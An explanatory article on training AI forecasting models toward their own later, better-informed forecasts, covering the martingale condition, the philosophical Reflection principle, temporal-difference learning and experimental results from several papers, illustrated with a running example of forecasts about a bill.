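# Training a model's earlier forecasts toward its later, better-informed forecasts

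## What it means to train a forecast toward a later one

A forecasting model takes a question about the future and returns a probability. Today it is usually a large language model that searches dated news, reasons about it in text and ends with a number. The standard way to improve such a model is to collect questions that have already resolved, have the model forecast them as if from an earlier date, and adjust its weights so that its probabilities move closer to what happened. The model can also be trained on its own later forecasts. Many questions stay open for weeks or months, so the model can forecast the same question several times as evidence arrives. A later, better-informed forecast can then replace the outcome as the training target for an earlier one, which researchers call bootstrapping.

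### One bill, three forecasts

In an invented example, a model is asked whether a legislature will pass a bill by 31 December. It gives a probability of 0.30 on 1 September, 0.45 on 1 October and 0.80 on 1 November. The bill passes, and the question resolves yes.

Each of the three numbers is a forecast, which is the model's probability of a yes given the evidence it had on that date. The outcome is what happened, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. In any pair of forecasts, the earlier forecast is the one with less evidence and the later forecast is the one with more, so October's is later than September's and earlier than November's. The target is the value that training pushes a forecast toward. For the September forecast, ordinary training uses the outcome, 1, as the target, while bootstrapping uses a later forecast, either 0.45 or 0.80.

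Hindsight information is anything that became available after the date of the earlier forecast. A committee vote on 20 September is hindsight for the 1 September forecast, but the 1 October forecast can use it as evidence. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, make the same distinction using a "question date", and the model may use only information available before that date. They distinguish the question date from the model's knowledge cutoff, which is the date its training data end.

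Training changes the model's weights so that the next time a bill looks the way this one did on 1 September, the model gives a forecast somewhat higher than 0.30. The recorded forecast stays the same. Whether the model should forecast higher depends on how other bills that looked like this one turned out, or how their later forecasts moved.

### Scoring a forecast

The two most used scores in this field are the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, (*f* − *o*)², and lower is better. The September forecast scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49, while a forecaster who always answers 0.50 gets 0.25 on every question. The log score is *o* log *f* + (1 − *o*) log(1 − *f*), and higher is better. When the outcome is yes, it equals log *f*, so the September forecast scores ln 0.30, or about −1.20. The penalty grows without limit as a forecast approaches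 certainty in the wrong outcome.

Some papers compute the Brier score by adding the squared errors over every possible answer, including "no". That scale runs from 0 to 2, and the September forecast scores 0.98 on it. Brier scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

Both scores are strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a score as proper if a forecaster does best on average by reporting the distribution she believes in, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score, where lower is better, if the true probability is *p* and the forecaster reports *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *f*, and the first is zero only when *f* equals *p*. If the bill's true chance on 1 September was 0.30, the expected score is 0.21 for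 an honest forecast of 0.30, 0.25 for a hedged 0.50, and 0.30 for a forecast of 0.

Bootstrapping replaces the outcome with the later forecast as the training target. The squared distance from the September forecast to the October one is (0.30 − 0.45)² = 0.0225, a much smaller correction than the 0.49 for the outcome. Whether the correction is in the right direction depends on how successive forecasts should relate to each other.

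### The martingale condition

A forecast should equal the average of the forecasts expected to follow it. Write *p*ₜ for the forecast at date *t* and *I*ₜ for the information available then:

*p*ₜ = E[ *p*ₜ₊₁ | *I*ₜ ]

This is the martingale condition, which means in practice that nobody can predict revisions. If the September evidence implied that October's number would on average be higher, the September number should already have been higher. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity, under the name temporal consistency, for models that classify a text as its words arrive.

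The condition constrains averages, so two individual forecasts can differ widely without violating it. Suppose that on 1 September the committee vote is equally likely to go either way, and that the model would forecast 0.45 after a favourable vote and 0.15 after a bad one. The average is 0.30, as the condition requires. Suppose also that the October news is equally likely to raise the forecast from 0.45 to 0.80 or lower it to 0.10, which average to 0.45. Even for a good forecaster, a rise from 0.30 to 0.80 then has a probability of one in four.

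There is a limit to how often such climbs can happen. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, note that a rational forecaster can go from 5% to 100% only 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, at most 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%, of questions that stand at 0.30, as the bill did, can later reach 0.80, and reaching that maximum requires every other question to fall to zero. Their example is a bet that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. The probability starts at 25%, rises to 50% if the first toss is a head, and falls to 0% if the second is a tail, and both updates are rational.

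Detecting a violation therefore takes many forecasts. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested language models by regressing the change in a model's stated belief on its starting belief. Under the martingale condition, the slope should be zero. The paper found violations across models and subject areas, including event forecasting, with beliefs tending to move further in the direction they already leaned. Most of those revisions happened within a stretch of reasoning, whereas the bill forecasts change over months of news, so the result does not directly apply to them. It is still reason enough to test whether a model's later forecasts meet the condition rather than assume they do. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) formally links the condition to calibration, the property that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of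 the time, and shows that the revisions alone are enough to test a sequence of forecasts for calibration.

The outcome is the last term of the sequence. If the condition holds all the way to resolution, 0.30 is the average of both the October forecasts and the outcomes. The two kinds of target then agree on average, and the choice between them depends on when each arrives and how much it scatters. The condition has to hold through the final step to the outcome, because a model that answered 0.50 to every question on every date would never make a predictable revision before resolution, yet it would be useless. This is why training still includes real outcomes.

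### Why not simply wait for the outcome?

Training on outcomes is slow because the questions must resolve first. In the question set that Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, the average question took 42 days to resolve, and many questions people care about take years. The outcome for the bill's September forecast may not be known until the end of December, but a better-informed forecast is available on 1 October. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem and add that outcomes are coarse. An outcome can be used to score the answer, but it reveals little about what the forecaster should have been tracking. Their system returns to open questions and draws lessons from how its own forecasts changed, though it stores those lessons as written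 guidance and does not change the model's weights.

Outcomes are also noisy. If 0.30 was the right September number, an outcome of 1 misses it by 0.70 and an outcome of 0 by 0.30, while an October forecast of 0.45 or 0.15 misses it by only 0.15. Maystre and colleagues trace the noise in early predictions to uncertainty about how the rest of the sequence will unfold and about what the answer will be once it has. A later forecast has less of the first kind because more of the sequence has already unfolded. The noise would average out over thousands of similar bills, but there may not be that many. Lee and colleagues give the example of US presidential elections, which come once in four years and differ each time. They also warn that long training on outcomes can drive a model toward 0% and 100%, a sign that its forecasts no longer reflect the evidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts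 with New Information?* (2025) makes a related objection, that grading a revision against the final result penalises justified uncertainty whenever something unlikely happens. A strictly proper score corrects for this over enough questions, but not over a few.

Outcomes can still be used for training. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model forecast 1,028 resolved events from several dates each, scored every forecast against the outcome, and lowered the model's Brier score on later events from 0.731 to 0.626 on the 0-to-2 scale. Any bootstrapping scheme has to either outperform this simpler method or work where it can't, on questions that haven't resolved yet or never will resolve clearly.

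### Where the idea comes from

The method is much older than language models. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a weatherman who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. He says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional approach waits until Saturday to correct both predictions. Sutton's approach raises the prediction for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's prediction is made. Sutton found the same method in Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of one board position toward its evaluation of the next. He also suggested using it to predict the winner of an election, with the prediction updated after each poll. Sutton and Tanner (2004), in *Temporal-Difference Networks*, called the method "learning a guess from a guess" and noted that in all earlier work the two guesses were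 about the same quantity at two points in time. The September and October forecasts of the bill are also two guesses about the same quantity.

In the conclusion of their 2024 paper, Halawi and colleagues made an early suggestion of this sort for language models that forecast events. They thought it possible to use models with later training cutoffs "to teach an earlier LM". The later model would write questions whose answers it knows and the earlier one does not, which they called postdiction. The earlier model would receive questions with settled answers, not the later model's probabilities.

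A year later, Lee and colleagues went further. They first considered using a prediction market's later price as the label for an earlier question, then proposed using the model's own later prediction when no market exists. Training a forecast on itself adds nothing, but a later forecast can reflect any information that came out in between. However, if the model is inaccurate, its later forecasts may be too noisy to learn from. The proposal appeared in a position paper that reported no experiments on model forecasts. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, has since described a closely related method, in which the model predicts its own next forecast and is rewarded for matching it.

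### Three ways to get a better-informed forecast

The first scheme is a chain of dated forecasts on the same question, with the wording and eventual outcome fixed while the dated evidence grows. On 1 September the model can search articles published up to that day, and on 1 October it can also search those from the month since. Each forecast is trained toward the next one, and the last is trained toward the outcome, which is temporal-difference learning in its simplest form. The October forecast is therefore the target for September's and is itself trained toward November's. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment that can supply such chains by replaying 1,568 resolved prediction-market events at three to ten dates each. Across twelve models with search tools, the average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the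 last third. It stayed flat without tools, so the models needed the incoming evidence to improve. Even the best model averaged 0.546 over all dates, worse than the market's 0.498.

In the second scheme, the extra information is in the model's weights. Two versions of a model answer the same question without being given any news. One, trained on data up to 31 August, answers 0.30. The other, trained on data up to the end of October, answers 0.80, and this becomes the target for the first. But two versions rarely differ only in their cutoffs. Lee and colleagues point out that newer models tend to forecast better in general, so the gap may come partly from newer information and partly from greater skill, and the two forecasts alone are not enough to separate these effects.

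The third scheme uses one model and two prompts. Both prompts pose the question as of 1 September, but one also contains articles from September and October. The model with the extra articles is the teacher, the model without them is the student, and training moves the student's forecast toward the teacher's. Since both use the same weights, any difference between their forecasts comes from the prompt. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes the general form of this arrangement, in which teacher and student share all their parameters and only the teacher receives the additional information. *Learning from the Future* (2026) applies it to recommender systems, which predict what a user will choose next. During training, the teacher sees both the user's earlier and later choices, while the student sees only the earlier ones. Only the student is deployed. The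 method also withholds from the student the part of the teacher's signal that the earlier choices could not have supported. For the bill, that would be the part of the rise to 0.80 that came from events nobody could have predicted from the evidence on 1 September.

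## When a later forecast is a better target than the outcome

Outcomes are noisier targets than later forecasts, but they are unbiased, whereas later forecasts may be wrong in the same direction across many questions. Training on more questions averages out the noise but not the bias. The better target therefore depends on how biased the later forecasts are and how many similar questions the model can learn from.

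### Noise against bias

Write *q* for the later forecast and *o* for the outcome, and suppose for now that *q* is calibrated. The variance of the outcome, meaning its average squared distance from its mean, then splits in two:

Var(*o*) = Var(*q*) + E[*q*(1 − *q*)]

Var(*q*) measures how much the news between the two dates moves the forecast. E[*q*(1 − *q*)] measures the uncertainty left on the later date, since a question that resolves yes with probability *q* has an outcome with variance *q*(1 − *q*). Training on *q* instead of the outcome removes this second source of noise, leaving only the movement in the forecast to average out.

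Suppose many bills looked the way this one did on 1 September, and by 1 November one in five stands at 0.80 while the rest have fallen to 0.175, slightly lower than in the earlier illustration. The mean is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.30, so 0.30 was the right September forecast. The variance of the November forecasts is 0.2 × 0.50² + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.0625. The variance of the outcomes is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and the difference of 0.1475 is the uncertainty that remained on 1 November. An average of 100 November forecasts is therefore about as precise as an average of 336 outcomes.

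Now suppose that every November forecast is 0.05 too high. The scatter stays the same, but the average settles at 0.35. After *n* similar questions, the expected squared error is 0.0625/*n* + 0.0025 with the later forecast as the target and 0.21/*n* with the outcome. These are equal at *n* = 0.1475 / 0.0025 = 59, so the later forecast is the better target only with fewer than 59 questions. Halving the bias to 0.025 raises this threshold to 236 questions, and doubling it to 0.10 lowers the threshold to about 15.

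A weighted average of the two targets does better than either alone. In this example, the best weight on the outcome is *n*/(*n* + 59), which starts near zero and rises with the number of questions. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in the September forecast that a model would learn.

| Similar questions | Outcomes only | Later forecasts only, 0.05 too high | Best mix |
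|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.094 | 0.092 |
| 59 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.020 |

The figure of 59 assumes that the bills are independent, but in a real question set, fifty bills before one legislature may all fail because the session ends early. It also counts only questions that the model treats alike, and nobody can determine that number by inspecting a neural network.

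The bias is also hard to measure. Comparing the November forecasts with the outcomes of 59 resolved questions gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of 0.05, which is as large as the bias itself. Detecting it at two standard errors takes about 236 questions, and outcomes become the better target well before that many have resolved. Mixing in outcomes from the start is safer than waiting for proof that the later forecasts are biased.

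Errors in the later forecasts do this damage only if they shift the average. Suppose the model overreacts to news and gives 0.90 where 0.80 is right and 0.15 where 0.175 is right. Both forecasts are miscalibrated, but their weighted average, 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.15, is still 0.30. Training would teach the model the right September forecast, with a little more noise.

### When to defer to a later self

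Philosophers have long debated whether a person should adopt today the opinion she expects to hold later. Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that she should, in a principle called Reflection:

P(*A* | *p*ₜ(*A*) = *x*) = *x*

Supposing that a forecaster will give *A* a probability of *x* at a later time *t*, she should give it *x* now. If she doesn't know what she will think, her probability today should be the average of the probabilities she might later hold, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This is the martingale condition applied to one person's beliefs.

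Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends the principle with a weather forecaster who, on the evening news, puts the chance of rain at 50% and revises it overnight for the morning forecast. If his manual for handling overnight data leads to a figure below 20% whatever the data are, his procedures are defective, because the evening forecast should be the best available estimate of the morning one. Van Fraassen adds that identifying the defect is a separate matter. The evening number may be too high, or the overnight procedure may push every forecast down, and only the record of rainy days can show which is wrong. Bootstrapping always moves the evening number toward the morning one, which makes a sound forecast worse when the overnight procedure is at fault.

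Reflection therefore holds only under certain conditions. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) derives two from the probability calculus and some idealising assumptions. The believer must be certain that she will revise her opinion according to her present conditional probabilities and that whatever she takes as evidence will be true. For a forecasting model, this means that we should trust October's forecast over September's if both answer the same question, October's uses all of September's evidence and more, and nothing foreseeable distorts it.

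Philosophers can take the first of these for granted, because *A* is the same proposition throughout. Meeting it in a training set takes some care, because a question like "Will the bill pass within 90 days?" refers to a different event each time someone asks it. A fixed deadline, as in "Will the bill pass by 31 December?", keeps the question the same on every date.

The standard counterexamples to Reflection show how the other conditions fail. In one, which Briggs takes from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this dinner. You will remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten, so you will give it a probability of 0.10. It would be absurd to adopt that probability now, with the plate in front of you. Evidence is lost in the same way when a model's October prompt holds only the latest month of articles. A committee hearing from August drops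 out, the October forecast drifts toward the usual passage rate for bills, and training moves the better-informed September forecast toward it. Including all the earlier evidence in the later prompt prevents this. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable changes. In training, that would suggest correcting the October forecast toward September's when evidence has gone missing.

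In Frank Arntzenius's subtler version, you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains, but if you had gone by sea, your guardians would have replaced your memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. When you arrive, you remember the mountains but can no longer trust the memory. A model is in a similar position if, in October, it reads a page dated August that someone may have edited since. It has the evidence but is right to discount it, even though the September forecast could rely on the same page.

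Impairment is the other familiar reason not to defer to a later opinion. Maher (1992) points out that you would be right to discount opinions you will form while drunk, and David Christensen imagines a drug that leaves people 99% sure they can fly. The equivalent for a model is a later run with a broken search tool or a prompt so long that the model loses track of the question. Van Fraassen replies that such states yield no genuine opinion to defer to, and that a person who has forgotten a particular day should have no definite opinion about it. But a model asked for a probability nearly always returns one, so whoever builds the training set has to discard the impaired runs.

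Some distortions are small enough to correct. In another of Maher's cases, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will make you completely certain of his answer. Briggs calculates that Persi is right 95% of the time, counting lucky guesses, so you should subtract 0.05 from your later certainty and give his answer a probability of 0.95. Briggs's general rule is to subtract the expected distortion from the later opinion. If confident newspaper commentary regularly pushes a model's forecasts too high, a developer can measure the overshoot on resolved questions and subtract it before using those forecasts as targets.

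In an example from Luc Bovens, a small-town scientist believes she has made a breakthrough but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, with good reason. Briggs concludes that she should lower her confidence now. So a revision's being predictable is not in itself a reason to distrust the later forecast. If bills with an enthusiastic sponsor look likely to pass every September and less likely every October because the votes fail to appear, the September forecasts are too high, and bootstrapping is meant to lower them.

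Briggs gives the example of a student who expects a philosophy course to change her standards of evidence. She should defer to her later self only to the extent that the course will improve her judgement. Whenever a developer retrains the model between the two forecasts, the same question arises of whether the change improves its judgement.

### Levy's experiments with probabilities as targets

Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), compared probabilities with outcomes as training targets to measure how much the noise in outcomes slows learning. The first experiment used school arithmetic because nobody knows the true probability of a real event.

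Levy trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open language model, in three ways on word problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. The first version earned more reward the closer it came to the correct answer, which stands in for a known probability. The second version's target was set by a weighted coin flip, so a problem with the answer 40 had a target of 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. The third earned reward only for writing its answer in the required format. Levy then measured how often each version gave the correct answer to the original problem. The rate was about 0.75 with the correct answer as the target, 0.65 with the coin flips and 0.675 with the format reward alone.

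Levy concludes that feedback from single outcomes was usually worse than no feedback on the answer, but the evidence for that is thin. The coin-flip score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.025, which is as large as the gap between it and the format-only score, and in one of two initial runs the coin-flip version came closer to the version trained on true answers. The gap of 0.10 between true answers and coin flips is much more convincing, at four standard deviations. Levy allows that a model could probably learn from either target, but orders of magnitude faster from true probabilities. Because a true probability has neither noise nor bias, the experiment shows the most that a later forecast could offer as a target.

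For real events, Levy used prices from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters forecast the site's 512 highest-volume yes-or-no questions from a short news summary. Levy rewarded them with the log score, using the market price in place of the outcome. The smallest model improved from −1.661 to −0.415, the middle one from −0.975 to −0.305 and the largest from −0.995 to −0.406. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that Levy did not train, scored −0.62.

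These scores measure agreement with the market, and Levy did not check the forecasts against what happened. Model size made no difference after training, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. With longer summaries, Claude gained considerably more than the small models did. One summary wrongly reported that a market on whether the Israel–Iran ceasefire would break had already resolved yes, and the trained model answered 100% while the market stood at 0.6%.

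A market price is also someone else's forecast. Levy collected each price at the same time as the news summary, so the target was no later than the forecast it corrected. The price was the better forecast because traders with money at stake had set it, using knowledge and judgement that a small model lacks. A model that trains on its own later forecasts gains only the evidence that arrived between the two, and any habit of misreading evidence affects both. The experiment therefore tests whether probabilities make good targets, but does not test whether a model can learn from its own later forecasts.

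Levy also trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on outcomes, using resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus and a tool that showed Wikipedia articles as they stood before the forecast date. The models ended up forecasting 50% for every question. Levy attributes this to noise in the outcomes, but these runs also used different questions and sources of information from the Polymarket runs. Noise is also an incomplete explanation, because unless about half the questions resolve yes, a model with no information about individual questions would score better by always forecasting the overall share that resolve yes than by forecasting 50%.

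In a note dated 25 October 2026, Levy accepts that the outcome-based results are weaker than they looked. Levy had used a training algorithm with a step that rescales rewards by their spread, and other researchers have since shown that the algorithm gives better-calibrated forecasts without that step. Levy also regrets not separating the training and test questions by date, and reports that eight of 1,024 summaries contained the market price or a figure close to it. Four of those eight bear on the main results. They could shift the gap between two models by at most 0.039, compared with a lead over Claude of 0.2 to 0.3.

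Other groups have trained on outcomes successfully. The *AlphaBet* experiment improved its model's Brier score that way. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that, after training on Brier scores, matched larger frontier models in accuracy and was better calibrated. Levy's failed runs are therefore poor evidence against using outcomes as targets.

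### The bias in a market price

Xu and colleagues write that outcomes and market prices "trade variance for bias". Prices supply many intermediate targets, but thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes can distort them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) adds that a price is hard to read as a probability when traders hold different beliefs. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the price was more accurate than the paper's language-model system on a set of heavily traded markets, but a combination that gave the system about a third of the weight outperformed both. The system's forecasts could have added nothing if the price had been the true probability.

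Lee and colleagues observe that a model that learns only from market prices will also struggle to surpass the market, and they recommend using prices alongside outcomes. They cite a scheme from Halawi and colleagues that sets a range between the market price and the outcome. If the market price is 60% and the event happens, any forecast from 60% to 75% counts as correct. Lee and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to prices from markets with few participants. A developer could similarly weight a model's later forecasts by how closely forecasts made at that stage have matched the outcomes of resolved questions.

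## Training a chain of forecasts by temporal-difference learning

Training could push the bill's September forecast toward the October forecast (0.45), the November forecast (0.80) or the outcome (1). Temporal-difference (TD) learning combines the three into one target, and it trains the October and November forecasts at the same time.

### The update, term by term

The 1988 rule from Sutton changes the model's weights, *w*, each time a new forecast arrives:

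Δ*w* = α (*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ) (∇*p*ₜ + λ∇*p*ₜ₋₁ + λ²∇*p*ₜ₋₂ + …)

The first bracket is the revision, which is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 between September and October. At the end of the chain, the outcome replaces the next forecast, so the last revision is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. The learning rate, α, is a small positive number that sets the step size. The gradient, ∇*p*ₜ, lists how much the forecast at date *t* would rise if each weight rose slightly, and so determines which weights to change and in which direction. The remaining terms apply the same revision to earlier forecasts, multiplied by lambda (λ), a number from 0 to 1, once for each step back.

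The bill's revisions are 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, which add up to 0.70, the difference between the September forecast and the outcome. When λ is 1, every revision counts in full, so the total adjustment to the September forecast is the same as if training had compared 0.30 with the outcome directly. Sutton proves that the two procedures change the weights identically in linear models. When λ is 0, only the first revision counts, and the target for the September forecast is 0.45. When λ is 0.5, the weighted sum of the revisions is 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.375, so the target is 0.675.

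If a developer retrains the model during September, the revision from the September forecast to the October one also includes the effect of the new weights. Sutton avoids this by computing both forecasts with the same weights. For the bill, the developer would run the September prompt again on the October model.

### Sutton's random walk

A forecaster can learn more from a later forecast than from the outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game in which a player reaches a new position, moves from it to a familiar one that loses 90% of the time, and then wins anyway. Training on the outcome would rate the new position as winning, whereas TD learning rates it as bad. The TD rating is better because the win came from luck after the familiar position. This reasoning assumes that the familiar position's rating is accurate.

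Sutton then tested the idea on a random walk along seven positions, A to G. Each walk starts at D and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A or G. The task is to predict the chance of finishing at G from each of the five inner positions. From B to F, the correct probabilities are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6, so Sutton could measure the error in the learned probabilities exactly. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and tried seven values of λ from 0 to 1.

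In one experiment the learner went through each training set repeatedly until its weights settled. The error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1, where the learner trains on outcomes. In the corrected figure, which the journal printed in an *Erratum*, the typical errors all lie between 0.19 and 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.01. In the other experiment the learner saw each set only once, and the best λ was about 0.3. The error was again highest at λ = 1.

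Training on outcomes finds the predictions that best fit the outcomes in the training set, but with only ten walks, those outcomes depend heavily on chance. Sutton proves that TD learning with λ = 0, given repeated passes through the training set, instead converges to the predictions that would be exactly right if the true probabilities of moving from each position to its neighbours matched the frequencies in that set.

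A higher λ works better with a single pass because at λ = 0 information travels back only one step per pass. If the bill's outcome corrects the November forecast in one pass, it affects the September forecast only two passes later. Sutton notes that a learner with stored data can avoid this delay by working backward, updating the last forecast first and using its new value as the target for the one before.

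### The temporal-consistency loss

Maystre and colleagues turned this rule into a loss for classifiers, including language models. It uses cross-entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with target *q* and forecast *p* is

H(*q*, *p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

This is the log score with its sign reversed and the target in place of the outcome. For a question with *T* forecasts, the temporal-consistency loss is

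L = H(*o*, *p*_T) + H(*p*′_T, *p*_T₋₁) + … + H(*p*′₂, *p*₁)

Each forecast except the last has the next forecast as its target, and the last has the outcome. The primes mark forecasts from a reference copy of the model whose weights stay frozen while the main model trains. The trained model then becomes the new reference copy, and the process repeats.

The general version adds λ, and setting λ to 0 gives the loss above. It computes the targets, *z*, backward from the outcome:

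*z*_T = *o*, and *z*ₜ = λ*z*ₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ)*p*′ₜ₊₁ for earlier dates

With λ at 0.5, October's target is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90, and September's is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.675, as before.

| Forecast | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 1 |
| October, 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| November, 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the bill had failed after the same three forecasts, September's target at λ = 0.5 would have been 0.425. So the outcome shifts the target by 0.25 at this setting, compared with 1 in ordinary training and 0 at λ = 0. If the bill is still open on 1 November, a developer can end the chain there and use the November forecast of 0.80 in place of the outcome. September's target is then 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.625, and the November forecast has no target yet.

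In their experiments, Maystre and colleagues computed the targets with the current weights instead of a separate frozen copy. They applied a stop-gradient, which treats the later forecast as a fixed number while the weights update. Without the stop-gradient, training would also pull October's forecast back toward September's.

### Why the method needs less data

TD learning reduces the data needed when sequences that start differently pass through the same intermediate states. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) illustrates this with a shop that tests 100 page designs. Each visitor sees one design at random, a few click through to the checkout, and a few of those buy.

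Suppose that each design gets 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click through to the checkout, and 10% of those buy. Direct training estimates a design's sales rate from its own purchases. There are only about five, so the typical error is about 45% of the true rate. TD learning first estimates the purchase rate at the checkout, using all 5,000 people who reached it from any design, and then multiplies that by the design's own click rate. This reduces the typical error to about 14%.

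Cheikhi and Russo prove a general formula for this gain. As the amount of data grows, the squared error of TD learning at a starting state *s*, divided by that of direct training, approaches a number they call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. This coefficient is a weighted average over *s* and every state that can follow it. The value averaged for each state is the share of all sequences reaching it that came through *s*. States get more weight if *s* often leads to them or if their next step is more uncertain. In the shop, the share is 1 for the page itself and 1/100 for the checkout, and the coefficient is about 0.10. This agrees with the fall in error from 45% to 14%, because (14/45)² is also about 0.10.

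The proof starts by writing the gap between an outcome and the true probability at *s* as the sum of the revisions along the way. If the probabilities are correct, those revisions are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Direct training averages whole sums, using only the sequences that passed through *s*. The TD error at *s* is also a sum, apart from a remainder that vanishes as the data grow, but each term is the average revision at one state over every sequence that reached that state, wherever the sequence began. A central limit theorem for each method gives its variance, and the coefficient is the ratio of the two variances.

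Maystre and colleagues adapted one of Cheikhi and Russo's examples to classification. Their chain has several layers of *W* states each. A sequence moves from each state to a uniformly random state in the next layer, and from the last layer it ends in yes or no with equal probability. For a state in the first layer, the squared error of TD learning is 1/*W* that of direct training. Simulations with 20*W* sequences matched this result.

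The example is unusually favourable to TD learning because the true probability is one half at every state. Nothing a forecaster learns along the way is informative, so all the uncertainty is in the final step, where pooling helps most. For the bill, by contrast, movement in the forecast up to November accounted for 0.0625 of the outcome variance of 0.21, and the uncertainty that remained accounted for 0.1475. That calculation assumed accurate November forecasts, but a model has to learn those from outcomes too. If one in ten of the bills in each November position had looked like this one in September, then by Cheikhi and Russo's formula the squared error of TD learning would be (0.0625 + 0.1475/10) / 0.21, or 37%, of direct training's. If all of them had, the two errors would be equal.

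Cheikhi and Russo also varied how soon sequences meet. In a 20-step process, TD learning's advantage over direct training shrank as the meeting point moved later and vanished when sequences met only at the end. In a 120-step process with five states per layer, TD learning's squared error was about a fifth of direct training's. Its squared error for the difference in value between two starting states was up to 100 times smaller than direct training's, because sequences that meet share the same later estimate, so any error in that estimate cancels. A forecaster might therefore learn how much a committee's support raises a bill's chances before it learns the chances themselves.

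### Results on text, arithmetic and images

Maystre and colleagues tested the loss on four collections of text: medical abstracts (OHSUMED), newsgroup posts (NEWSGROUPS), film reviews (IMDB) and news articles (AG-NEWS). They trained a language model with 125 million parameters to predict each text's category after every token (a word fragment). For comparison, they trained the same model directly toward the correct category at every token (λ = 1). The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over ten runs, with direct training first and the temporal-consistency loss second.

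| Collection | After 4 tokens | After 16 tokens | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHSUMED | 30.5 / 33.7 | 65.5 / 68.3 | 81.1 / 81.8 |
| NEWSGROUPS | 27.7 / 33.4 | 40.1 / 44.7 | 89.0 / 88.5 |
| IMDB | 63.5 / 64.7 | 74.7 / 75.7 | 94.4 / 94.9 |
| AG-NEWS | 80.0 / 81.4 | 92.6 / 93.0 | 94.8 / 95.0 |

The gains are largest after four tokens, where the category is hardest to predict, which is encouraging for early forecasts of slow questions. Direct training did better by half a point on complete newsgroup posts. A separate model trained only on 16-token openings beat both methods on the first 16 tokens of those posts, with 47.3%.

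On OHSUMED, Maystre and colleagues also trained models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A directly trained model had to be about ten times larger to match one trained with the temporal-consistency loss. They made this comparison only on OHSUMED, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere.

Maystre and colleagues' other application is closer to forecasting. As a language model writes a solution to a school arithmetic problem, a verifier predicts whether the final answer will be right. For each of 7,473 training problems, they sampled 32 solutions from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The temporally consistent verifier was clearly better than the directly trained one early in a solution. After eight tokens, it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time.

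They used the verifier to abandon weak attempts early. The model started twice as many solutions as it would finish, the verifier scored them after ten tokens, and only the better half continued. For the same accuracy, this took 23% to 33% fewer tokens than finishing every attempt and choosing the best. That reduction reflects both the loss and early stopping, so stopping early with a directly trained verifier would presumably have saved some tokens too.

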